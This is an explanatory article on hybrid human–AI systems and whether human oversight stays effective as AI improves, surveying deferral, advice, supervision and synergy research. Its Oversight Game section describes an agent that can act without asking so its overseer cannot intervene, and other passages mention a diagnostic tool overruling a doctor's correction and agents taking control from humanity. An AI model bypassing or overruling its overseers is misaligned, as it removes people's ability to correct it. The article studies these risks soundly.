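# Hybrid human–AI systems and whether human oversight lasts as AI improves

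## What hybrid human–AI systems are, and what oversight of them requires

A hybrid human–AI system consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work together to produce a result. In a typical case, software analyses a CT scan of the head, highlights regions that may show fresh bleeding and estimates the probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the scan and the highlighted regions and decides what goes into the report.

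Augmentation means that the radiologist finds more bleeds with the software than without it. Synergy is a harder standard, because the pair must also beat the software alone. It depends on complementarity, meaning that the human and the AI differ in what they know or in the mistakes they make. If both miss exactly the same bleeds, combining their findings won't catch any of those bleeds.

The hospital also needs someone to notice and respond when the software goes wrong. This is oversight, and it is a different job from reading scans, even when one radiologist does both. Much of the argument about hybrid systems is over whether people can keep doing this job as AI systems become stronger, faster and more numerous.

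### From symbiosis to hybrid intelligence

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) modelled human–computer partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to reproduce and to eat, respectively. To show that people needed such a partner, he cited a record he had kept of his own working hours in 1957, though he admitted that this was a sample of one. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He proposed giving this work to the computer. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the computer had no routine.

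In one of the field's founding texts, Licklider treated the partnership between people and computers as temporary, though of unknown length. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and thought that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. A study group for the Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. By Licklider's reckoning, that left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they would keep that role.

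He also described systems that look like symbiosis but, in his view, are not. They "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal", and the people who remain in them do whatever nobody managed to automate. An overseer whose job is to handle the cases that the AI cannot yet handle nearly fits that description.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was more concerned with improving people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems than with what machines might do alone. He imagined an architect designing a house on a screen with help from a computer "clerk", which works out, among other things, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

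Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a human together with the language, tools and methods in which that human is trained. In his view, the amplified intelligence belongs to this whole system. A change in one part affects the others. For example, a machine that quickly copies and rearranges old drafts makes more complicated plans practical, and those plans require new ways of working. To show how a worse tool would affect the other parts, he tied a pencil to a brick, wrote with it, and asked what would have happened to record keeping and careful argument in a civilisation that had no better tool. His view raises a problem for oversight, because if the intelligence belongs to the whole system, good results do not show how much of the work the human could still do, or check, without the machine.

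*Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence* (Krinkin, Shichkina and Ignatyev, 2021) adopts Akata and colleagues' 2020 definition of hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and reaches goals that neither could reach alone. This definition includes only successful combinations, so a radiologist and a program that together do worse than the program alone would not count. It seems better to call any combination of human and machine intelligence a hybrid system and to measure separately how well it performs.

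Krinkin and colleagues argue that before people can say a hard problem has been solved, they must be able to define it, want it solved and check the result. Human understanding therefore has to grow along with the machine's. Otherwise, people hand over functions they cannot perform themselves and risk gradually losing control over strategic goals as well as single decisions. This argument is not based on data. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, responds to the same worry with a design rule that humans keep the leading role and the final decision. The rule gives people the final decision but does not establish whether they are able to make it.

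### From one pair to a cognitive ecosystem

The radiologist's report may go to a surgeon who plans the operation with other software, then to an insurer that uses its own model to check the claim, and perhaps to the vendor of the scan reader, which trains the next version on it. Many hybrid systems that interact, including AI systems that interact with one another, form a cognitive ecosystem.

An ecosystem can produce bad results even when every human–AI pair in it does well. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) give the example of navigation services, which offer each driver a sensible route but may still send too many drivers down the same roads. In a traffic simulation they review, such services could increase travel time and CO2 emissions once the share of drivers using them crossed a threshold. Drivers will not discover this overall effect by checking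 their own routes, however carefully they do so.

Pedreschi and colleagues define co-evolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. In this feedback loop, developers train a system on data from users' choices, the system's suggestions influence what users choose next, and those choices enter the next round of training. In one study they review, a simulation of predictive policing, the software sent officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers found crimes there, partly because they were present to see them, and their reports went back into the software, which then sent still more officers. After many rounds, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical record.

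Pedreschi and colleagues focus on recommender systems, the software that suggests posts, products and routes, and set medical diagnostic tools apart as aids to specific tasks. But feedback loops can also form in medicine. Krinkin and colleagues describe a system that picks out characteristic patterns in patients' involuntary limb movements. Specialists link the patterns to stages of disease and revise their diagnostic methods, and their labels are then used to retrain the system. It is hard to establish how strong such loops are. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the available data typically record what users chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. Whatever their strength, these loops pose a problem for oversight because the system helps shape the people who are supposed to correct it.

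### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. The definition came from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law tried to agree on what human oversight is.

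Oversight has to be deliberate. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result is useful, but a hospital has oversight only if it assigns people to the role, trains them and gives them a place in the organisation.

Gaube and colleagues use the head-scan case to separate the task layer (the software, the radiologists who use it, and the clinical protocols) from the oversight layer, where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a safety officer monitors the software's performance for drift. Oversight can also run at several speeds. A radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's report exercises real-time oversight. A designer who follows the software over many scans and eventually retrains it exercises systemic oversight, and a compliance officer who uses patient reports to force retraining exercises compliance oversight. People can therefore lose one kind of oversight and keep another.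 The seminar's participants concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many models interact.

Judging oversight by the harm it prevents is sensible, but nobody observes the harm that would have happened without it. A hospital that wants to know beforehand whether its oversight arrangement can work needs something it can inspect.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

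Causal power means the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much is enough depends on the case. A factory robot may need a stop button. With software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the fault to the provider. The overseer lacks causal power when the stop button is broken or the organisation routinely ignores their objections. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective options "pseudo-options".

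An overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. If the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from the ones the vendor trained the software on, and nobody tells the radiologist, she is allowed to override the scores but has no reason to think she should. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, can cause the same failure even when she can see that evidence.

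Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. People can lose it because of alcohol, exhaustion or the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person cannot help losing focus. Hiring more conscientious people would not solve this.

Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. An overseer could sabotage the system, but productivity targets are a more likely problem. A manager who rewards radiologists for scans cleared per hour gives them a reason to agree with the software. Tedium may also weaken an overseer's intentions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in computer science and psychology to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had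 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Focusing on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade was one of the approaches they found more positive. The study included only four workshops, but overseers could plausibly shift their attention from the riskiest cases to the ones they enjoy.

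Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. They therefore equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an organisation cannot make someone responsible just by putting their name on a form. People given responsibility in name only seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

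The account leaves open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", which depends on the system being overseen. A radiologist who knew enough to check last year's software may not know enough to check this year's, even though neither she nor her authority has changed. Oversight can therefore fail without anyone deciding to weaken it if the capability gap (how much more able the system is than its overseer) widens.

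### Nominal and effective control

A second line of thought, about "meaningful human control", began with weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. In 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It still has no agreed definition.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a theoretical basis in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an act if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

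Tracking requires that the whole system's behaviour respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a hospital has good reason to catch every dangerous bleed, even if that means false alarms, then software that its vendor has tuned to keep alerts rare fails this condition. Tracing requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. This condition fails if the vendor's engineers understand the software but consider the hospital answerable, while the doctor who signs the report accepts the blame but has little idea what the software can do.

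Neither condition requires a person to control the system directly at every moment. This makes them attractive for systems too fast to supervise that way, but an arrangement could in principle satisfy both even if nobody could stop it once it was running. To judge whether oversight lasts, we need a simpler distinction between nominal and effective control. A person has nominal control if they hold the formal right to approve or stop an AI system, whether or not that right changes outcomes. People have effective control if they can in fact notice what the system does and correct, restrict or replace it.

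A radiologist who signs every report has nominal control, but she shares in effective control only if her presence would make a difference when the software erred. Liu and Xu describe a diagnostic tool that accepts a doctor's correction and then overrules it. Merely nominal control can be worse than useless. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, and critics of oversight suspect that it serves to legitimise imperfect systems.

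Whether a hybrid system outperforms its human and AI parts is a separate question from whether people keep effective control as the AI part grows. The two are easy to confuse, and Gaube and colleagues count synergy, where the combination outperforms both parts, as the most demanding way for oversight to be effective. Suppose a radiologist and her software together beat either alone on this year's scans because she catches a handful of odd cases. She might still not notice if the software began to miss a kind of bleed she rarely sees after an update, and the hospital might be unable to read its scans if it had to switch the software off. A hospital can also keep every means of correcting the software and find that its doctors' corrections lower accuracy. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that institutions adopt many AI systems to do better than human experts, then appoint those experts to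 oversee them.

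## Four ways of sharing work between people and AI

How much an overseer can notice and correct depends on how an organisation splits the work. Suppose a small lender has to judge which applicants will repay. It has software trained on past loans and a loan officer who can telephone an employer or ask about a gap in someone's accounts. The lender could have the software advise her on every application. It could use a rule to send each application either to the software or to her, which is called deferral. It could give them different parts of the same application, or let the software handle applications from start to finish while she supervises.

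### Advice

In the advice arrangement, the software processes the application form and credit history and returns a recommendation. The loan officer reads the same file, adds anything she has found out herself, looks at the recommendation and makes the final decision on every loan.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) break this arrangement into three judgements: what the human would decide alone, what the AI decides, and the final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. In one, the officer would rightly have refused a loan but approves it when the software recommends it. Campagner and colleagues call this detrimental over-reliance and link it to automation bias. In another, which they call detrimental self-reliance, she would wrongly have refused the loan and still refuses it when the software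 correctly recommends approval.

A lender that sees only the bad final decisions can't tell whether the officer is accepting the software's errors or rejecting its corrections, and fixing one problem can make the other worse. If the lender teaches her to distrust the software, she will avoid some of its errors but also reject some of its corrections. To tell the two problems apart, the lender has to record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation.

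Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, note that people over-rely on an AI's second opinion when it is wrong, and that a person working with such advice rarely outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. They therefore favor having either the human or the AI judge each case.

### Deferral

Deferral needs more data than advice does. Besides past applications and their outcomes, the developers need a record of how the officer, or people like her, judged those applications. They use this data to build a classifier, which predicts whether an applicant will repay, and a deferral rule, which assigns each new application to either the classifier or the officer for a final decision.

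An obvious rule is to give the officer the cases where the classifier is least certain. An older method, rejection learning, does this, but it ignores how accurate the officer is. Suppose the lender receives 100 applications, the officer has time for 20, and the classifier and the officer predict repayment with the following accuracy.

| Applicants | Number | Software is right | Officer is right |
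|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried employees | 60 | 95% | 90% |
| New businesses | 20 | 60% | 55% |
| Seasonal workers | 20 | 80% | 95% |

The software alone gets 85 applications right (57 + 12 + 16), and the officer alone would get 84. If the software hands her the 20 cases it is least certain about, she gets the new businesses, where she does even worse than the software, and the total falls to 84. If she gets the seasonal workers instead, the total rises to 88, even though the software is fairly confident about them, because she can ring the farms and ask when the harvest ends.

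Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, make the same point with a doctor who is even worse than the software at detecting melanomas without pigment. Their method, learning to defer, trains the classifier and the deferral rule together to minimise the expected loss of the whole system:

L = Σᵢ [(1 − πᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + πᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, dᵢ)]

For application i, yᵢ is the outcome, mᵢ is the classifier's prediction and dᵢ is the officer's. The loss ℓ is larger the further a prediction is from the outcome, and πᵢ is the probability that the rule passes the application to the officer. Training changes mᵢ and πᵢ but cannot change dᵢ, because the developers do not control the officer. Rejection learning replaces her loss, ℓ(yᵢ, dᵢ), with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that, with suitable penalties, the two methods have the same objective if her loss is the same on every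 case, which is rarely true of a real person.

The objective can also include a penalty for unfairness. If the officer is biased against a group of applicants, a less biased classifier should decide more of that group's cases. In experiments, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate and less biased. But Madras and colleagues simulated the human decision-makers (one accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent) because real decision data were hard to obtain.

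Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal rule hands a case to the human exactly when the human is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. The software has to estimate this from the data it has, so it can take account of how often the officer has been right about similar applications, but not of what she will learn on the telephone.

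Mozannar and Sontag also explain why developers should train the classifier and the rule together. An officer might always be right about the larger of two groups of applicants, while the classifier can only draw a straight line between those who will repay and those who won't, and no straight line works for everybody. Developers who first train the classifier for the lowest average error will probably get a line that fits neither group. If they train it along with the rule, the classifier can fit the smaller group well and the rule can leave the larger one to the officer. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) analyse the benefit of training for the human's weaknesses and design methods that need as few examples of the human's predictions as possible.

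Finding a good classifier and deferral rule is computationally hard in general. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues studied a simple case in which the classifier and the rule each divide the applications with one straight boundary, and some pair of boundaries makes no errors. An efficient algorithm can find a perfect straight boundary for a classifier alone whenever one exists, but they proved that with deferral, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

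For the proof, they imagined a human who refuses everyone. The system then approves an applicant only if the classifier approves them and the rule does not pass the case to the human. The approved applicants therefore lie where two regions with straight boundaries overlap, and earlier work had shown that such overlaps are hard to learn from examples.

This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out useful deferral systems. Mozannar and colleagues offer an exact method for moderately sized problems and an approximate one that scales better and did well in their tests. But if a lender's deferral system performs badly, a good one may still exist.

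Finding the best advice can be similarly hard. If the lender sorts loans into risk grades, the software might give the officer a shortlist, such as "C or D", to choose from. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that finding the shortlists that make people most accurate is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists if P and NP differ, as most experts believe. In their simulations, however, a simple algorithm found nearly optimal shortlists.

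Deferral can fail in practice because the rule keeps assigning cases according to the officer's old record, even after she gets tired, improves or leaves for another job. She also never sees the applications that the classifier keeps, so she can't notice its errors there unless the lender sends her a sample. The correct answers may also be missing. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

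The ideal rule also gives no reason to keep a person involved once the software is more accurate than she is. If next year's version is right about 96 per cent of seasonal workers, the rule will send the officer no cases. That may be the most accurate choice, but the objective doesn't account for whether she stays in practice or could catch a later failure. Mozannar and colleagues show how to cap the share of cases that go to the human, but a lender that cares about oversight might want to set a minimum share.

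### Division of subtasks

The lender can also split each application into parts. The software reads the bank statements, checks the identity documents and adds up existing debts. The officer interviews the applicant, judges the business plan and combines all the findings. She normally makes the final decision on the loan, but the software's results for its own parts are final unless somebody checks them.

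Krinkin and Shichkina (2022), in *Cognitive Architecture for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Intelligence*, point out that people and machines can both carry out functions such as searching, classifying and translating. Which of them does a function better depends on factors such as the amount of data and how precisely the problem is specified. It can also depend on the time of day, since a person who starts out clearly better than the machine may be worse after hours of work. Krinkin and Shichkina therefore propose that the system monitor people's mental state and reassign tasks when necessary.

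Under this proposed design, the system would monitor its overseer, possibly by measuring her brain and heart activity. If software also decided when she was too tired to continue, it could remove her from a task just as she objected to its work. A lender could avoid this by having a colleague decide instead.

Krinkin and Shichkina gave machines the job of finding statistical patterns and people the job of interpreting them, arguing that software could not interpret. A lender that divides the work by what software cannot do will also have to revise the split regularly as the software improves.

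Errors tend to slip through when one part of the work is handed to the next. If the software overlooks a second mortgage, the officer will base a careful interview on the wrong debt figure. She can still refuse the loan, but to find the error she would have to redo the work that the lender gave the software to spare her.

### Supervision and the Oversight Game

Under supervision, AI agents act while a human watches and can intervene. The lender's software now requests documents from applicants, makes offers and releases funds. The officer sees a stream of actions and warnings. She makes the final decision only if she intervenes before an action takes effect and the system allows it.

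*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this arrangement mathematically. Overman and Bayati are more concerned with people who come to trust an agent too much, or cannot keep up with its decisions, than with an agent that deliberately evades control. They add a control layer around the agent without changing its original training.

At each step the agent proposes an action, such as paying out £20,000. The AI then chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. In the other three combinations, the proposal goes ahead.

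If the AI plays instead of asking, the officer cannot stop the payment even if she is watching. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. But safety then depends on the AI asking. When it doesn't, the officer lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

The main guarantee concerns an AI that switches from asking to playing in one situation while the human's strategy stays the same. If the switch leaves the AI at least as well off, it cannot leave the human worse off. This depends on two assumptions:

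- The interaction is a Markov potential game. A single function, the potential Φ, tracks the interests of both sides, so that when either side alone changes its strategy, its own expected long-run payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's payoff is then Φ plus a remainder U, which depends only on the AI's strategy.
- Asking is a burden. When the AI switches from asking to playing, U does not fall.

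To prove this, suppose the AI is at least as well off after the switch. Then Φ has not fallen, and by the ask-burden assumption, neither has U. The human's payoff is Φ + U, so it cannot have fallen.

The hardest part is therefore making the assumptions true. The simplest way is to give the AI and the human the same reward, but then the theorem adds little, since anything good for one is by definition good for the other. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as specifications that designers should meet. In their shared-reward version, the lender would have to say in advance which actions are unsafe and set penalties for taking them, for asking and for overseeing.

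The ask-burden assumption could fail in an ordinary office, because answering the agent's questions may keep the officer familiar with its mistakes. If the potential function does not include that benefit, the agent could gain by asking less even though the officer would be worse off.

Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker guarantee for cases where interests differ. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ at each step, and the AI benefits from switching to playing, the switch can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99, the value they used to train one of their agents, the limit is 400κ. Small differences at each step could therefore add up to a large loss.

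In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to cross a grid and then put lava in its path. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the route, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Once the researchers had trained the control layer, the agent reached its goal without entering the lava, though both sides still intervened in 28.2 per cent of steps. So an overseer who is worse than the agent at the task can still make the agent safer, provided the overseer can tell which moves are dangerous.

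Another experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email, payment services and smart locks, while a second language model plays the human overseer. At risky points, the AI learned to ask 99.4 per cent of the time on average, and the overseer learned to check 99.8 per cent of the time. At safe points, the rates fell to 3.9 and 2.7 per cent. Two learning systems can therefore coordinate on when to use oversight, but the scenarios guaranteed a safe next step whenever the AI asked and the overseer checked. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work, so we don't know whether a busy loan officer would check as reliably, or recognise a bad payment when she saw one.

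### Cyborgism

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued against supervising AI systems as a way to do their own research. *Cyborgism* (2023), a post by Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes as janus, responded to an OpenAI plan in which automated assistants would do much of the research and people would mostly oversee them. Connor Leahy, of the AI safety company Conjecture, coined the term "cyborgism."

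The argument begins with base models, which are language models before their developers train them to follow instructions. A base model continues whatever text it receives. It has no stable goal, loses coherence in long documents and gives very different results between runs. Engineers have to fix these weaknesses to turn it into a research assistant, but Kees and janus argue that each fix is also a step towards autonomous agents that could take control from humanity.

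One proposal is to leave the model as it is and have a person supply the goals and judgement. Some of the model's weaknesses then become useful. For example, a model with highly variable output will occasionally produce an excellent idea, and the person can discard the rest.

Their main example is Loom, a tool that displays a model's continuations as a branching tree. Suppose the loan officer wants to know why more seasonal workers are defaulting. She writes the opening of a memo, has the model continue it in ten ways, keeps and edits one, and branches again from there. With practice, she learns to predict what the model will do. A "cyborg", in this sense, is a human working with a model through tools that extend the human's agency instead of replacing it. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the idea, lists two programmes where people were researching it that year, AI Safety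 Camp and SERI MATS.

Critics ask how anyone could tell whether the human really keeps control. The proposal depends on a test for this, and nobody has yet supplied one. The officer chooses among ten continuations, but the model wrote all ten, and if they share a bias she may never see an alternative. Some users have described losing any sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text. Kees agreed in a comment that answering the critics' question seemed critical to building systems in which the human remains fully in control.

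Another problem is that the human limits how fast the work gets done. If the model takes over half the work and the officer does the rest at her usual pace, her output can at most double, however fast the model is. If it takes over 90 per cent, her output can increase at most tenfold. An autonomous agent would not have to wait for her, so organisations that compete on speed have a reason to drop the human. The post also concedes that its tools could do harm by speeding up AI research in general.

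The case for cyborgism also relied on the base models of the time being poor agents. Developers have built agents anyway, and Overman and Bayati take them as their starting point. A person can still work as a cyborg, but that gives her no control over agents that others have deployed.

### Which decisions leave human hands

With advice, the officer decides every loan, although the recommendation may influence what she looks for. With deferral, the software decides some loans, and the rule determines which applications she reviews. If the lender divides up the subtasks, she may sign every loan, as with advice, but the software settles facts her decision depends on, such as how much the applicant already owes. Under supervision, the agent also chooses what to do next and when, and in the Oversight Game it chooses whether she can intervene.

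People still make the design decisions beforehand, such as how many cases to send to a human, which actions count as unsafe and how large a penalty the agent gets for interrupting someone. In most offices, managers and software vendors will make these decisions, not the loan officer. If they raise the penalty to save her time, the agent will tend to ask her less often, even though she keeps her formal right to intervene.

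## When a human and an AI together beat the better of the two

A doctor who uses an AI system more accurate than she is can improve by accepting all its answers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this raises the question of why a human should be involved at all, ethical and legal reasons aside. Accuracy is a reason to keep her only if she and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, which is called synergy.

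### The condition for synergy

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether 1,000 patients have a certain disease. The doctor is right with probability h = 0.80 and the AI with probability q = 0.90. Their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the doctor is right or wrong. The patients then fall into four groups.

| Who is right | Share of patients | Number out of 1,000 |
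|---|---|---|
| Both | hq | 720 |
| Only the doctor | h(1 − q) | 80 |
| Only the AI | q(1 − h) | 180 |
| Neither | (1 − h)(1 − q) | 20 |

With only two possible answers, the doctor and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Assume that the final decision keeps any answer they agree on. Everything then depends on the 260 disagreements. Let a be the share of the 80 patients for whom the final decision rightly follows the doctor, and b the share of the 180 for whom she wrongly overrides the AI. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains a · h(1 − q) and loses b · q(1 − h). It beats the AI if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that

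b/a < h(1 − q) / [q(1 − h)]

With these numbers the limit is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A doctor who overrides the AI in 75 per cent of the cases where she should, and in 25 per cent of those where she shouldn't, has a ratio of 0.33. She corrects 60 of the AI's errors and introduces 45 new ones, so the pair gets 915 patients right, against 900 for the AI alone.

Suppose the vendor supplies a new version that is right 99 per cent of the time. Only the doctor is right about 8 patients, and only the AI is right about 198, so the limit falls to 0.04. Even perfect judgement about when to override would add only 8 correct answers. If she goes on overriding as before, she corrects 6 errors and introduces about 50, and accuracy drops from 99 per cent to less than 95. To beat the new version while still catching three-quarters of the errors she could correct, she would have to override it in less than about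 3 per cent of the cases where only the AI is right.

The limit is also the odds that the doctor is right when she and the AI disagree. Against the new version those odds are 8 to 198, so she is wrong in about 96 per cent of disagreements. These odds already take her own diagnosis into account, so she needs some other evidence that this case is one of the 8 in which she is right.

If the doctor is more accurate than the AI, the pair has to beat her instead, so the AI's advice must correct more errors than it causes.

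### Shared errors and private information

Assuming independent errors is generous, because a blurred scan is hard for both the doctor and the AI. Suppose the doctor and the first AI are as accurate as before but are both wrong about 60 patients instead of 20. Only the doctor is then right about 40 patients, and only the AI is right about 140. This halves the most the pair could gain and lowers the limit on b/a from 0.44 to 0.29. If both are wrong about 100 patients, no gain is possible.

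Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated how much people and machines make the same mistakes. They had 145 people and five image classifiers, all old by today's standards, label 4,800 distorted pictures. The underlying confidence scores correlated at about 0.4 between a human and a machine, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

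Because of this lower correlation, a human and a machine could do better together than two humans or two machines, even when one of them was the weaker classifier. But this happened only when their accuracies were fairly close, and a large enough gap would have removed the advantage even with no correlation at all. The comparison was with other pairs, not with the better of the two working alone. A statistical model combined the answers, so the result doesn't show how well a person would have combined them.

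Private information can make the human's errors less like the AI's. Suppose the doctor learns from talking to her patients about medicines missing from their records, and so is right about the 20 patients whom she and the AI would both have misjudged. The group in which only she is right grows from 80 to 100, and the limit rises from 0.44 to 0.56. The information also gives her a specific reason to override the AI in those cases.

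*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what the human and the AI each know as a set of cues drawn from a common pool. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the AI uses 100 cues and a doctor knows 80 of them, λ is 0.8. For a person who combines evidence perfectly, the AI's advice becomes less useful as λ rises, but its value never falls below zero. In the model, an AI that improves by collecting more cues from the same records picks up cues the human has and cues the human lacks in roughly fixed proportions, so λ stays about the same. λ can change if the AI gets new sensors or the doctor starts attending to different things.

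Amin and colleagues also show how much a second independent opinion can add. Suppose a disease affects 0.1 per cent of patients, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70 per cent of true cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one on its own means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1 per cent. Together they can then rightly treat someone whom neither would have treated alone. The table of 1,000 patients leaves out this gain because, in it, any answer the doctor and the AI agree on stands.

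But the calculation is only valid if the two flags are independent. People tend to treat them as independent even when both come from the same X-ray, a mistake known as correlation neglect. The doctor then counts the same evidence twice. In the model, the harm depends on how much the doctor's and the AI's evidence overlaps. When the overlap is low, even a weak AI helps her. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and only a stronger one helps. When it is high, it is best for her to decide alone while the AI is weak and for the AI to decide alone once it is strong.

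### Reliance patterns and the dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues drop the assumption of independence and count the actual outcomes. They call the eight possible outcomes reliance patterns and write each as three digits, for the human's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the doctor was right, the AI was wrong, and the final decision followed the doctor.

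They define two properties:

- Human Correction holds when 101 is more common than 010. In other words, when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is usually right.
- Algorithmic Correction holds when 011 is more common than 100, so that decisions siding with the AI against the human are usually right.

If the final decision always keeps an answer that the human and the AI agree on, synergy occurs exactly when both properties hold. When the AI is more accurate than the human, Human Correction alone is enough. This is the same condition on b/a, without assuming that errors are independent.

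A more general theorem covers pairs that sometimes change an answer they had agreed on. To beat the AI, the excess of 101 over 010 must be greater than the excess of 110 (both were right, but the final decision was wrong) over 001 (both were wrong, but the final decision was right). To beat the human, the excess of 011 over 100 must be greater than that same excess of 110 over 001.

These theorems follow from counting, so they hold for any pair but can't predict synergy. A hospital that has the records to check them can also see directly whether the pair did better than either member alone. The theorems are more useful for finding out which kind of disagreement is reducing accuracy.

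A common goal, "appropriate reliance", is also not enough to ensure that the pair beats the better of the two. Campagner and colleagues define it as accepting correct advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. Our doctor would meet this standard if she overrode the first AI in 75 per cent of the cases where she should and 45 per cent of those where she shouldn't. But she would correct 60 errors and introduce 81, leaving the pair with 879 correct answers, below the AI's 900.

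Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to seven clinical case studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The values of a and b below follow from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.59 |
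| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.90 | 0.19 |

Clinicians and AI together outperformed the better of the two in all three studies where the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call the failure in those four studies the "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can make people less involved, and that people who rely on it too much stop catching its errors.

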